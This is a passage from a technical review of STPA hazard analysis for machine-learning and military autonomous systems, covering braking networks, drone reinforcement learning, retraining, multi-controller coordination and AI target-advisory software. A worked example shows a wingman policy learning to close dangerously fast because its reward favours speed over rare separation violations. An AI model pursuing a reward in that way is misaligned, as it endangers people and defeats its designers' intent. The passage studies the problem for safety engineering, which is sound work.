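Qi and colleagues identify two gaps in the 31 studies. First, only two studies modelled how developers build the system as well as how it operates, and both were about the safety and security of autonomous vehicles. The other 29 modelled only operation. That may be enough to find the root causes of a conventional machine's failure, but the causes of a network's failure can lie in its data, design or training, which an analyst who studies only its operation will not see. Second, no study looked inside a component. Each treated the network as a single unit, although Qi and colleagues think analysts could find causes and remedies more effectively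 by examining its layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output.

### DeepSTPA on an emergency brake

Their own method, DeepSTPA, keeps the steps of STPA but enlarges the control structure in both directions. Qi and colleagues demonstrate it on automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when a collision is near and the driver has done nothing or has reacted too slowly. A deep Q-network makes the decision. For each action *a* that is available in a state *s*, it estimates a value Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from then on, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate:

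chosen action = argmax over *a* of Q(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the true value of braking is a hypothetical 7 and the true value of not braking is 2. If the network estimates 7 for braking but 8 for not braking, the car does not brake. The only fault is the estimate for not braking, since every component worked as its designers intended.

The analysis begins with three losses: damage to the vehicle, damage to things around it, and injury to a person. The published example links the UCAs to these losses without listing hazards in between.

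Qi and colleagues start with the control structure from an earlier STPA of a braking system, a loop of sensors, controller and actuators. They add the stages of development as further control loops, in which the developers are controllers and their design decisions are control actions. In the first stage, developers prepare the environment by writing the reward function and the simulated traffic scenarios. They then train the network, evaluate it and install it in the car. Arrows lead from the car in use back to each earlier stage, so an analyst who finds a problem on the road can trace it to the decision that produced it. A second extension shows the network's layers as separate parts.

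In the third step they search this larger diagram for UCAs. They keep the four standard types but divide "provided" into wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed, to cover errors typical of machine learning. Their examples come from all three parts of the diagram.

| Unsafe control action | Where it arises | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1. Developers write an incomplete reward function. | Preparing the environment | The network never learns a secondary goal. |
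| UCA-2. Developers choose wrong training settings. | Training | The trained model performs badly. |
| UCA-3. The network does not provide the correct braking signal. | Operation | The car does not brake as it should. |
| UCA-4. A filter in an image-processing layer covers too wide an area or moves in steps that are too large. | Inside the network | The layer extracts too little information from the scene. |
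| UCA-5. The estimated value of an action differs from its true value. | Inside the network | The network picks the wrong action. |

Ordinary STPA finds UCA-3 easily. The other four help to explain it.

In the fourth step, analysts look for causal scenarios, and Qi and colleagues give four for UCA-5. The network may generalise poorly to data it was not trained on. Training may have balanced trying new actions against repeating successful ones badly. The network may have needed more examples than it received, or the rewards may have been too infrequent to guide it. From these they derive four requirements: make the training data more varied, balance exploration using a recognised method such as ε-greedy, replay past experiences during training, and add intermediate rewards.

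These requirements are much weaker than the analysis behind them. They are standard advice for training such a network, and none contains a number that a tester could check. The team's own diagram already includes the replay of past experience, along with the replay buffer setting. The ε-greedy method makes the program try a random action a small part of the time, which is useful in a simulator but dangerous on a road. There should also be a requirement that exploration stops before the car is in use, but the four published requirements don't include one.

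Treating the reward as a developer's control action is the more convincing of the two extensions, because it brings in a cause that an operational diagram cannot show. The layers add less, because UCA-4 describes a developer's design choice, much like the training settings in UCA-2, and UCA-5 restates in the algorithm's terms that the network chose wrongly.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. They rate STPA as finding hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but they also rate time, cost and difficulty as low for STPA and high for DeepSTPA. No independent analysts tried both methods. The extra time and difficulty matter because STPA is already demanding. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports earlier findings that STPA takes too long for rapid software development and that developers often lack the expertise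 for it.

### One dangerous command with two causes

An invented military case shows what the development side adds. Suppose an operational successor to the Have Leash wingman has no pilot aboard and uses a camera to judge its distance from the lead aircraft. In the UCA, its neural network commands a closing speed above 10 feet per second when the wingman is within 300 feet of the lead aircraft, which can cause a collision.

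One loss scenario begins in operation, when the sun is low behind the lead aircraft and glare fills part of the wingman's camera image. No training image contained such glare, and the network responds as if the lead were much farther away. It issues a command that would be right at 600 feet when the true distance is 250 feet. The safety constraint on the aircraft is that the wingman must stop closing whenever the distance estimated from the camera image differs by more than a set amount from the distance calculated from the position the lead transmits by radio.

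The other scenario begins in development, and the camera works perfectly. The developers gave the network 100 points for completing a rejoin, took away 1 point for every second it lasted, and took away 200 if the wingman came too close. In the simulator, a fast approach takes 40 seconds and comes too close in 5% of runs, while a slow approach takes 60 seconds and never does. Their average scores are:

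fast: 100 − 40 − 0.05 × 200 = 50

slow: 100 − 60 = 40

Training therefore favours the fast approach. The network has learned exactly what the developers rewarded.

A larger penalty only partly solves the problem. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the fast approach scores 100 − 40 − 50 = 10 and loses. But an equally fast approach that comes too close in only 1% of runs scores 100 − 40 − 10 = 50 and wins again. Under any finite penalty, a policy that violates the limit rarely enough can still score highest. The constraint in this scenario therefore applies to the development team, which must count violations separately from the reward and must not release a policy that exceeds a stated violation rate, however high its score.

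Neither remedy replaces the other, because images with glare would not change what the reward favours and a better reward would not help the network judge distance against the sun. Run-time assurance could stop both commands if its filter did not depend on the same camera. But the filter would then have to correct a policy that closes too fast on nearly every flight, and repeated interruptions to the rejoin may prevent the wingman from completing its mission.

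### Finding loss scenarios by experiment

The reward scenario was easy to find because someone had invented it. With a real policy, the analyst starts from the behaviour and has to work out the cause. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose doing this through experiments, using a method they call RL-STPA. The US Army funded the work under a contract on machine learning in armaments, and two of the researchers work for DEVCOM, the Army's research and development command. But they tested the method on a simulated civilian task, in which a small quadcopter carries a parcel through a forest.

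The analysis defines the losses, hazards and constraints as in ordinary STPA. The losses are injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed mission. The hazards are that the drone comes too close to an obstacle, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The constraints are that the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver the parcel within half a metre of the target.

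RL-STPA then departs from STPA by dividing up the mission instead of diagramming the controller. Analysts can split the mission by time, group states in which the network's internal activity is similar, or rely on experts to say where one task ends and another begins. Only the evaluation is divided this way. The network still trains on the whole mission, because Senczyszyn and colleagues want to keep the behaviour that emerges when it balances all its goals at once. For the drone, they used successful flights to identify three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

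The drone trained for 20 million time steps, after 50 trials to choose the training settings. The published results concern obstacle avoidance. The drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and has to reach a point equally far away on the other side. For this subtask the team scored flights with a separate penalty:

penalty = −5 × (d_thresh − d_lidar) / d_thresh

Here d_thresh is the minimum distance and d_lidar is the distance that the drone's laser sensor measures. If the minimum is 0.25 metres, the penalty is 0 at that distance, −3 at 0.10 metres and −5 at contact.

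They next write UCAs, treating "obstacle avoidance" as a single control action. The drone may fail to avoid an obstacle (UCA-1), take avoiding action when there is no obstacle (UCA-2), react too late (UCA-3), or react too weakly (UCA-4). "Obstacle avoidance" is the analysts' name for a stretch of behaviour, not a signal the network sends. Grouping the behaviour this way lets them apply the four standard headings to a policy with too many individual commands to examine.

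To find loss scenarios, the analysts disturb the simulation and record when the drone fails. The plan covers sensor noise, delay and blocked views; motor lag and noise; wind up to 40 miles per hour; fog; and moving obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues search a grid of these settings and use importance sampling, which concentrates the trials where they are likely to be most informative. A full grid with five levels of each of seven disturbances would have 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take more than 1.5 million flights. The published test varied only the wind and the arrangement of trees.

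| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No wind | 100% |
| Wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| Wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| Wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| Wind of 18 m/s | 40% |
| Cluster of three trees, no wind | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to UCA-4. In wind of 9 metres per second, the drone sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly. UCA-4 as written covers only weak reactions, and the overly strong ones found in the search were not on the list of UCAs.

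The team uses its findings to set limits on the drone's use and to change its training. It concludes that the drone is safe to deploy among obstacles like those in training and in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. It also adds a training stage of 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. The team then repeats the analysis, starting from the division into subtasks, until the drone meets its safety criteria.

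The limit on use is hard to accept on the team's own definitions. With one tree and no wind, the drone reached the far side in all 20 flights but broke the minimum separation on the way. That is the first hazard on their list, but the success rate counts only arrivals. At 4.5 metres per second the rate was already 95%. The sample is also small, and 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in seven. The extra penalty for closeness shows that the team recognised the separation problem, but they leave the results after retraining to later work. There is no published evidence yet for the step that most distinguishes RL-STPA from ordinary testing, in which the analysis makes the policy safer.

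Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They cannot guarantee that the method finds every loss scenario, and the grid may miss rare cases. They can show that failures are associated with certain conditions, but have little insight into why the network fails in them. The division into subtasks depends on expert judgement, the search needs a lot of computing, and a real forest may contain dangers that the simulator lacks. RL-STPA also needs a trained policy before the search can begin. The Have Leash team used STPA to write requirements before anyone built the system, and a project that waited for RL-STPA would lose that advantage.

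### Whether the steps themselves have to change

Senczyszyn and colleagues call for a "radically different approach" to modelling the controller, but others have done a lot with the original approach. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023), from the Naval Postgraduate School, applies it to two civilian systems, a score that rates patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs and a face-recognition program for the police. For face recognition, the paper draws one control structure for operation and another for development, with the algorithm at the bottom of both. It treats the development team as a controller of three processes: framing the problem and choosing data, modelling, and deployment with later monitoring. The analysis identified 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions (UCAs). In one UCA, the team fails to define measures of success that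 take social harm into account, which can lead to a warrant for the wrong person.

Qi and colleagues say the original method cannot cover this area, but Jatho and colleagues covered it in the same year with only slight changes of wording. Leveson's general control structure has always had one hierarchy for development and another for operation. The analysts in 29 of 31 studies chose to leave development out; the method did not require it.

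The drug study also found a fault much like the one in the wingman's reward. The programmes aimed to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but the score's training target was the illegal diversion of drugs. Jatho and colleagues say that STPA revealed this mismatch in its first steps, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it. Since those researchers had already published it, the analysts may have known what to look for. They had no access to the data sets or the official versions of either system, and relied on manuals, patents and similar documents. Such documents can show that a training target is wrong, but are unlikely to show which images are mislabelled.

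Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, take a position in between. They applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an image generator, and a reinforcement-learning system that sets insulin doses for diabetics. The steps carried over but needed "targeted adaptations". The search for UCAs hardly changed. Drawing the system boundary was harder because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. A boundary drawn tightly around the model was of little use. In the insulin system, control passes to the learning program once the system is in operation, so the analysts drew a separate boundary for operation and included the program in it as a controller.

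Those who go furthest want a separate process. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) builds on HAZOP, an older technique in which analysts use guide words to look for deviations from the design. It treats the development of the model as a separate level, on the ground that an analysis of the whole system would miss deviations such as wrongly labelled data. In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, Devoid and Middendorf argue that even a good software safety programme cannot cover learned components, partly because software engineers may not know how to judge training data. They would add analyses of the component's role in the system, its operating conditions, its data and the model. Both engineers work for a contractor that has developed such a process, so they have an interest in the answer.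 Their point about skills is fair, though, because a team without anyone who can judge a data set will not find its faults with either method.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as standard STPA, but a more substantial disagreement is over whether analysts can find out why a controller errs by reasoning from a diagram. Those who think they can may point to pilots, whom STPA has always included as controllers even though nobody has a written specification of a pilot. But analysts know a good deal about how pilots go wrong, from experience and from asking them. They have no comparable knowledge of a new network, and Senczyszyn and colleagues could not have learned from a control diagram that their drone's success rate falls from 95% to 55% when the wind doubles.

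The evidence so far favours keeping the first three steps of STPA, with the developers included as controllers in the control structure, and adding data analysis and experiments to the fourth. This evidence is thin because it consists of worked examples by the people who proposed each method, and none of the examples had independent teams apply two methods to the same trained system.

### Retraining after fielding

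An analysis describes a system at one moment, but a learned component may soon change. The National Academies consider continual retraining necessary for systems in open worlds, where new kinds of object keep appearing. If a new type of vehicle appears, someone has to collect examples, retrain the perception system and adjust the controls that depend on it. Rismani and colleagues found a recurring class of loss scenario in which an update, retraining or wider use outpaces the existing safeguards. They consider this class unique to AI and say that STPA does not typically cover it, because analysts have applied the method to systems with fixed capabilities.

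After the network is retrained, the losses, hazards and system-level constraints still hold. The control structure also holds if the network keeps the same inputs, outputs and authority. Most UCAs also still apply, because they describe dangerous commands regardless of what produces them. The analysts have to redo the loss scenarios that concern the network and replace all the evidence that came from the old version.

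The drone's wind limit, for example, applies only to the policy that flew the tests. After extra training in strong wind, the new policy may do better at 9 metres per second and worse in calm air, since the mix of training conditions has changed. When one line of ordinary code changes, an engineer can trace which functions depend on it and retest those. Retraining may alter every number in the network, so testing only the new conditions is not enough. RL-STPA accounts for this by returning to the subtasks after each round of training.

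Updating the network can also make the safeguards outside it outdated. A safety pilot who has learned that the wingman always slows down early has a mental model of the old policy, and may wait too long to take over after an update, even if the new policy is better on average. The update therefore has to come with new information for the people who supervise the wingman and a new check on how often the safety filter intervenes.

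One way to keep an analysis current is to treat the update itself as a control action and apply the four headings to it. For a fleet of uncrewed wingmen, the UCAs might include these:

- Developers install an update that they have tested only in the new conditions.
- They do not update the network after a new type of aircraft enters service.
- They update some aircraft in a formation before the others, so that two wingmen respond differently to the same manoeuvre.
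- They stop training before the new policy has regained its old performance in calm air.

Some systems change themselves while they operate. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, keep all the steps of STPA for these systems and add one, in which the analyst classifies each change:

- Type 0 changes do not affect safety-critical functions.
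- In Type I, the system chooses from a fixed set of options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
- In Type II, each option is safe only in certain conditions, and the system must check them before it switches.
- In Type III, engineers cannot list the options or show them to be safe in advance, so the system has to assess them as it runs.

Each type has further failures for the analyst to look for. In Type II, the system may use outdated information to check the conditions. In Type III, it may also switch to a fail-safe setting late or not at all.

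One of Diemert and Weber's examples, classed as Type III, is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that adjusts its own speed and sensors. They found 45 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and wrote 60 loss scenarios, with only one or two per UCA because there were too many possible combinations. In one scenario, a sensor slows down and the vehicle correctly detects this, but its stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it chooses a speed too high for the sensor and records false measurements. Diemert and Weber did not test whether their additions find more than ordinary STPA would, and they suggest a trial with two groups of analysts to find out.

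Their classification extends fairly naturally to networks that engineers retrain on the ground, although it was not written for them. An aircraft that carries several tested policies and switches between them according to the weather would be Type II, and its analysts could examine every policy before take-off. An aircraft that kept learning in flight would be Type III. Its analysts could still state which commands are dangerous, but nobody would have tested the policy that issued the commands.

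## Several controllers at once: crewed aircraft, uncrewed aircraft and drone swarms

STPA assigns each unsafe control action to a single controller. That format suits a single neural network or safety filter. But armed forces are now planning formations in which pilots, ground operators and several machines control parts of the same mission, and some hazards depend on what two or more of them do together.

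Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same altitude. They miss if one climbs and the other descends, but they may collide if both climb or both descend. An analyst therefore cannot tell whether one aircraft's climb is safe without also considering what the other aircraft does.

A hazard can also arise when no controller takes a necessary action. In a hypothetical example, a crewed fighter and an uncrewed wingman can both watch an enemy missile radar. The pilot sees the wingman turn towards the radar and leaves the watching to it. The wingman's software detects that the fighter's sensor is pointing the same way and moves on to its next task. Each has a sensible reason to stop watching, but neither aircraft would now notice a launch.

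An analyst can express this in ordinary STPA as "the wingman does not watch the radar when the pilot is not watching it either", but none of the four standard headings prompts the analyst to consider the pilot. Requiring both aircraft to watch the radar all the time would remove the hazard, but it would also remove much of the benefit of sending two aircraft.

### What ordinary STPA finds

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the ordinary method can cover. In the system it analyses, one operator supervises several drones through a program called the fleet controller. The operator states the mission's aims, and the fleet controller proposes a plan. If the operator approves it, the fleet controller sends each drone its tasks.

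One of the UCAs is that the operator approves a plan too late, when it no longer suits the mission. Several scenarios could lead to this. In one, the plan becomes urgent after the fleet controller sends it, but nothing alerts the operator. In another, the fleet controller revises the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version. If a careful review takes 40 seconds, for example, and a new plan arrives every 30 seconds, the operator never finishes a review. The mission then stops, even though the operator is right to be careful and the fleet controller is right to use the latest data.

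The full analysis produced 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. One question was which controller must check that a command is still appropriate if time passes between approval and execution. The analysis revealed that no controller had been assigned this check, although STPA has no step for finding unassigned responsibilities.

Two members of that team later worked on an extension of STPA. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) call STPA powerful but say it needs more guidance to cover such interactions systematically. The drone analysis supports this criticism. Ordinary STPA can find a combined fault, but whether it does depends heavily on the analyst's imagination.

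### Coordination as a cause

In the earlier *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), Kip Johnson (not the Johnson of the drone study) argues that safety depends partly on coordination whenever decision-makers depend on one another. Johnson added steps to STPA and CAST for examining how coordination can lead to unsafe control, and called the results STPA-Coordination and CAST-Coordination. Analysts using these methods consider four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs.

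The elements include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. An analyst can go through them for any UCA and ask whether a missing or faulty element would explain it. For the unwatched radar, they suggest quite different causes:

- **Authority.** Nobody has decided which aircraft must watch the radar.
- **Communication.** The wingman reports that it is leaving the radar, but the message does not reach the pilot.
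- **Predictability.** The pilot expects the wingman to continue a task until told to stop, but its software drops the task when a more urgent one appears.
- **Common understanding.** The pilot and the wingman agree that the wingman will watch "the northern radar", but there are two radars to the north and each has a different one in mind.

Each cause needs its own constraint. The commander must assign the task, the wingman must repeat its message until the pilot acknowledges it, the software must give warning before it drops a task, and both aircraft must identify radars by position. A better radio would help only with the lost message. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) express this point of Johnson's as "coordination ≠ communication" in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*. In the 1994 shootdown over Iraq, the crews had radios, but their orders about using them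 were incompatible.

Johnson tried STPA-Coordination on the current problem of integrating uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and compared the results with an existing official functional hazard analysis. STPA-Coordination gave additional insights into dangerous coordination scenarios and additional recommendations. This comparison is better evidence than a worked example alone, but Johnson invented the method, applied it and judged the difference, so the result may owe something to his skill and interest in coordination. CAST-Coordination, the version for analysing accidents, was tried on a 2003 Patriot missile shootdown.

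### Nine dynamics of collaborative control

Members of human teams change roles, take over from one another and fill in what a colleague has missed. Designers want machines to do the same. Kopeikin and colleagues start from this human teamwork and define nine such dynamics in STAMP terms. The examples in the table are invented.

| Dynamic | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their process models consistent. | A pilot and a drone agree on which aircraft are hostile. |
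| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate directly with each other. | Two drones settle which of them will cross first. |
| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers help complete one another's control loops. | A drone reports a position that a pilot needs for steering. |
| Shared authority | Several controllers may take the same action. | A pilot and a ground station can each order a drone home. |
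| Transfer of authority | One controller hands control to another. | An operator passes a drone to a colleague. |
| Dynamic authority | The actions open to each controller change. | A drone may choose its own route once it loses its radio link. |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The order of command changes. | A second pilot takes over as leader of the formation. |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave the group. | A drone with a low battery flies home. |
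| Dynamic connectivity | The links between controllers change. | A hill cuts off one drone from the others. |

To account for some of these dynamics, Kopeikin and colleagues add to the control structure by giving each controller a model of its collaborators as well as of the process it controls. In the radar example, the pilot had an accurate model of the radar but not of the wingman.

The researchers also classify interactions by seven structural features: the types of controller, their hierarchy, whether they cooperate, which ones are connected, how they exchange information, how fixed their roles are, and whether engineers designed them together. The last feature is likely to matter to allied forces. Two drones that first meet on a mission may each follow a sound rule for giving way, but the rules may conflict.

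To see how common the dynamics are, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, covering systems such as formation flying, drone light shows, swarms and collision-avoidance equipment. In this sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. The researchers warn that the sample does not represent all systems, so it cannot show how fast collaborative control is spreading. It does suggest that designers' plans go beyond operators' experience.

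### Unsafe combinations and how many there are

Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), turns this framework into a hazard analysis called STPA-Teaming. Where STPA looks for unsafe control actions, STPA-Teaming looks for unsafe combinations of control actions by several controllers. The search covers four problems of authority:

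- In a gap, no controller takes an action that the situation requires.
- In an overlap, several controllers take an action that only one should take.
- In a faulty transfer, control passes from one controller to another too early, too late or incompletely.
- In a mismatch, the controller that acts is the wrong one, as when a drone without a suitable camera takes on a search.

Analyzing several controllers together is difficult because their actions can combine in many ways. In an example from Kopeikin and colleagues, two controllers can each take two actions. Each controller either provides or does not provide each of its actions, so there are 2^4 = 16 combinations. For *n* controllers with *m* actions each, there are 2^(*n* × *m*) combinations, compared with only 2 × *n* × *m* cases if an analyst considers each controller and action separately.

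| Controllers | Actions each | Cases taken separately | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 512 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

An analyst who spent one minute on each combination in the last row would need more than 17,000 hours, or over eight working years. The table also leaves out timing. For two controllers and two actions, Kopeikin and colleagues add eight pairs in which one controller starts or stops an action before the other starts or stops a different one. The analyst must also consider the context of each combination because, for example, a gap in watching a radar is harmless when the radar is off.

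Kopeikin manages this growth with an algorithm that uses abstraction to group combinations, so that the analyst can consider many at once, and automates part of the search. A simplified scheme, which is not Kopeikin's own, illustrates how grouping reduces the number of cases. For each action, the analyst asks only whether no controller, exactly one or more than one provides it. Five actions then give 3⁵ = 243 cases, however many controllers there are. Without grouping, four controllers would give more than a million.

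The scheme saves work by ignoring which controller provides which action. It still shows gaps, where no controller provides a necessary action, and overlaps, where too many do, but it hides mismatches between controllers and actions. With four controllers, the group in which exactly one controller provides each of the five actions covers 4⁵ = 1,024 different assignments, including four in which a single controller does everything. The analyst therefore has to split a group into its separate assignments whenever the identity of the controller could matter, and an error in that judgement can hide a hazard.

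After finding an unsafe combination, an analyst using STPA-Teaming first considers what could have happened inside each controller to cause it, and then causes related to the nine dynamics. The analyst then considers other causes, such as faulty sensors, much as in ordinary STPA. For the two aircraft that both leave the radar, the analyst would first ask why each left, and then why neither knew what the other was doing.

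### Handing over control between people and machines

The order of events in a handover decides whether there is a gap or an overlap. If a pilot who is handing the task of watching the radar to a drone stops before the drone starts, nobody is watching. If the drone starts first, both watch for a while, which does no harm. A sensible constraint is that the pilot keeps the task until the drone confirms that it has found the radar.

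The same constraint could be dangerous if the task were steering. A pilot and a program that both steer one aircraft may give opposite commands, and a brief gap in control during straight flight could be safer than an overlap. The Have Leash design avoids this overlap with a switch that lets only one set of commands reach the airframe. No single order is safe for all handovers, so the analyst has to examine each action separately.

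The number of simultaneous handovers also matters. Elias Johnson, Kopeikin and their colleagues cite studies from 2007 in which one operator could directly control only four or five vehicles but could supervise about 12. They warn that an operator who has to override the automation and return to direct control may become overloaded. If bad weather made all 12 drones hand back control at once, the operator would have seven or eight more than he or she could fly, even though each drone had followed its own rule correctly. Testing one drone at a time would not reveal this problem.

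Designers could limit how many drones can request direct control at once and give the rest a safe default, such as circling or landing. Better automation since 2007 has probably changed the numbers, but any operator can still handle only a limited number of drones. The constraint therefore has to apply to the group as well as to each drone.

### Teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that an earlier hazard analysis had already covered, and found causal factors that the earlier analysis had not. Both analyses covered the same system, so a difference in design cannot explain the result. However, a second analysis of any system may find something new, and a fair test would have given other analysts the same extra time with ordinary STPA. The comparison shows that the earlier analysis was incomplete, but it is weaker evidence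 that the nine dynamics led to the new findings.

The thesis also links each result to the design decision behind it. For example, if designers let both the pilot and the ground station command a drone, they can follow the links from that choice to the unsafe combinations it makes possible. They can then decide whether the flexibility is worth the extra constraints or whether to give one controller sole authority. This is more useful early in a project, when the division of authority is still easy to change.

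Pennington (2024) applies Kip Johnson's method to a similar team in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design*, a master's thesis that Johnson supervised at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. The thesis analyses the Loyal Wingman concept, in which autonomous aircraft fly alongside crewed fighters. Their mission is air dominance, or gaining control of the air. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations.

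Pennington carried out the analysis in a computer model of the system, using SysML, a standard language for describing engineered systems. An add-on called RAAML supplies elements for safety analysis, and Pennington proposes changes to its guidance so that it covers coordination. Such a model links each loss scenario to the UCA it explains and to the controllers involved. If the designers change what the wingman may do without asking its pilot, they can follow the links to the scenarios they have to reconsider, rather than searching for them in a written report.

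Pennington and colleagues report that the modelling took 54 hours and that the later steps needed more creativity and more knowledge of the system. The figure is useful because few accounts of STPA include the time it takes. However, it comes from one application, and Pennington and colleagues note a possible learning effect in the first two steps. A larger team might also spend much of its time on discussion, which an individual's modelling hours would not include.

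The same four researchers then published a journal article on the method, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). One of them, Kerianne Hobbs, also worked on the Have Leash analysis. The institute's work shows that the method can produce a long list of design considerations for a team that exists only as a concept. Tests with real operators are needed to find out how many of the 290 scenarios and factors would matter in flight.

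### Drone operators in the Valkyrie programme

In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Norwegian researchers Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied STPA-Coordination to a certification course run by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, where they could observe real operators. The course teaches operators to use Valkyrie, a system of small drones unrelated to the American XQ-58A Valkyrie aircraft. Its three types of drone can avoid collisions, land precisely and carry out surveillance with the help of machine vision. The Norwegians have used the system in military exercises for surveillance, support to artillery and similar fire missions, and searches without radio contact.

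The course lasts five days, with a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Operators control up to three drones, using the same screen interface in the simulator and during real flights. They alternate between mission operator, who assigns tasks and watches the scene, and vehicle operator, who handles launch, landing and batteries.

Stensrud and colleagues collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and records of the debriefings. They used them to model the control structure and to look for UCAs under the nine elements of coordination. The main breakdowns involved authority, communication and predictability:

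- Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, particularly when they were switching roles. This delayed tasks.
- The system's alerts, such as "new detection", were effective but sometimes came so thickly that operators missed information or responded late.
- Operators were unsure which sensor a drone would give priority to and whether it would continue a task.

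The operators followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines in both sessions that the paper describes. Automatic fallback procedures also worked reliably when a drone lost its link or its battery ran low. The problems came from what the operators believed about one another and about the drones.

To examine the role changes, Stensrud and colleagues drew a network whose nodes are functions, such as assigning tasks or managing batteries. The links between nodes represent commands, information or the need to coordinate. For example, a warning from the vehicle operator that drone 2 has a low battery is information, and an order to track a vehicle is a command. This kind of network is useful when people exchange roles, because the functions keep their places in the network when different people perform them. It can also reveal a bottleneck where many links meet at one function.

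The analysis led to proposals for the interface, the training and the drones. The interface should show each task's status, make clear which role has the authority to give a command, and filter alerts so that the important ones come first. Training should include scenarios with adversaries who change their behaviour. Engineers should strengthen two fail-safe modules, HAL and Captain Sully, which take over when normal control is no longer possible.

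These are reasonable responses to what the observers saw, but some are far from testable constraints. "Filter alerts", for example, does not specify which alerts an operator may safely miss, so a filter could reduce overload but hide a detection that the mission operator needs. A stricter version would name the alerts that must always get through and set a maximum delay for each.

The evidence is limited to two sessions on a single day, 1 February 2024. High wind gusts interrupted one session, and the detailed analysis covers the other, which the operators completed in poor visibility under low cloud. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the constraints and training directly improved predictability, clarity about authority and the alignment of people and drones. They report no measurements from before and after the changes, so the observations support the list of problems much better than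 the claim of improvement. The paper also claims that the method achieved a completeness that ad hoc analysis could not, but it does not compare the two on the same sessions.

Three drones per operator is also a small swarm. The number of pairs that might have to coordinate grows from three with three drones to 66 with 12 and 1,225 with 50. Larger swarms may avoid some of this growth if each drone deals only with its neighbours, but the alerts still have to reach a person. The researchers plan to use the simulator to rehearse difficult coordination before flights, and it could expose operators to larger groups at little risk. They acknowledge that it lacks the time pressure and emotional strain of a live mission, which limits how far coordination learned there carries over to flight.

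## AI that advises on targets and plans

The Valkyrie drones send their operators alerts such as "new detection". An alert affects where the operators look and what they order next, even though it doesn't steer an aircraft or fire a weapon. Software that advises on military targets influences its users in the same way, but the stakes are much higher.

In a control structure, software that advises on targets and plans is part of the feedback path, and the officer remains the controller. If the software labels a school as a barracks, the error does no harm until an officer believes the label and gives an order based on it. In Step 3 of STPA, the analyst therefore writes the unsafe control actions for the officer's orders, and in Step 4 considers the software's errors as reasons why the officer might give them.

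Software can also mislead an officer without reporting anything false. If it ranks 500 possible targets and puts a missile launcher at number 400, the officer may never read that far. The diagram is accurate only if the officer really decides. An officer who approves every recommendation has left the choice of targets to the software, so the analyst should treat the software as a controller.

A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike packages. Anthropic's language model Claude, which runs inside Maven, ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications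 for the strikes. These justifications are also feedback, but unless somebody checks them against separate evidence, they only restate the system's own assessment of the target in legal language.

### Losses when harm is the purpose

The Have Leash team could list "a person dies or suffers injury" as a loss because nobody wanted the test to hurt anyone. In an analysis of a weapon, the same wording would make every successful attack on enemy soldiers an accident, so the analyst has to specify whose death counts as a loss and in what circumstances.

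*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) lists four losses for a drone swarm that guards a military base: loss of life or injury, loss of equipment or property, loss of the base-defense mission, and loss of sensitive information. These work well enough for drones that only watch, but if the drones carried weapons, the analyst would need to specify whether "loss of life" covers guards, intruders or passing civilians.

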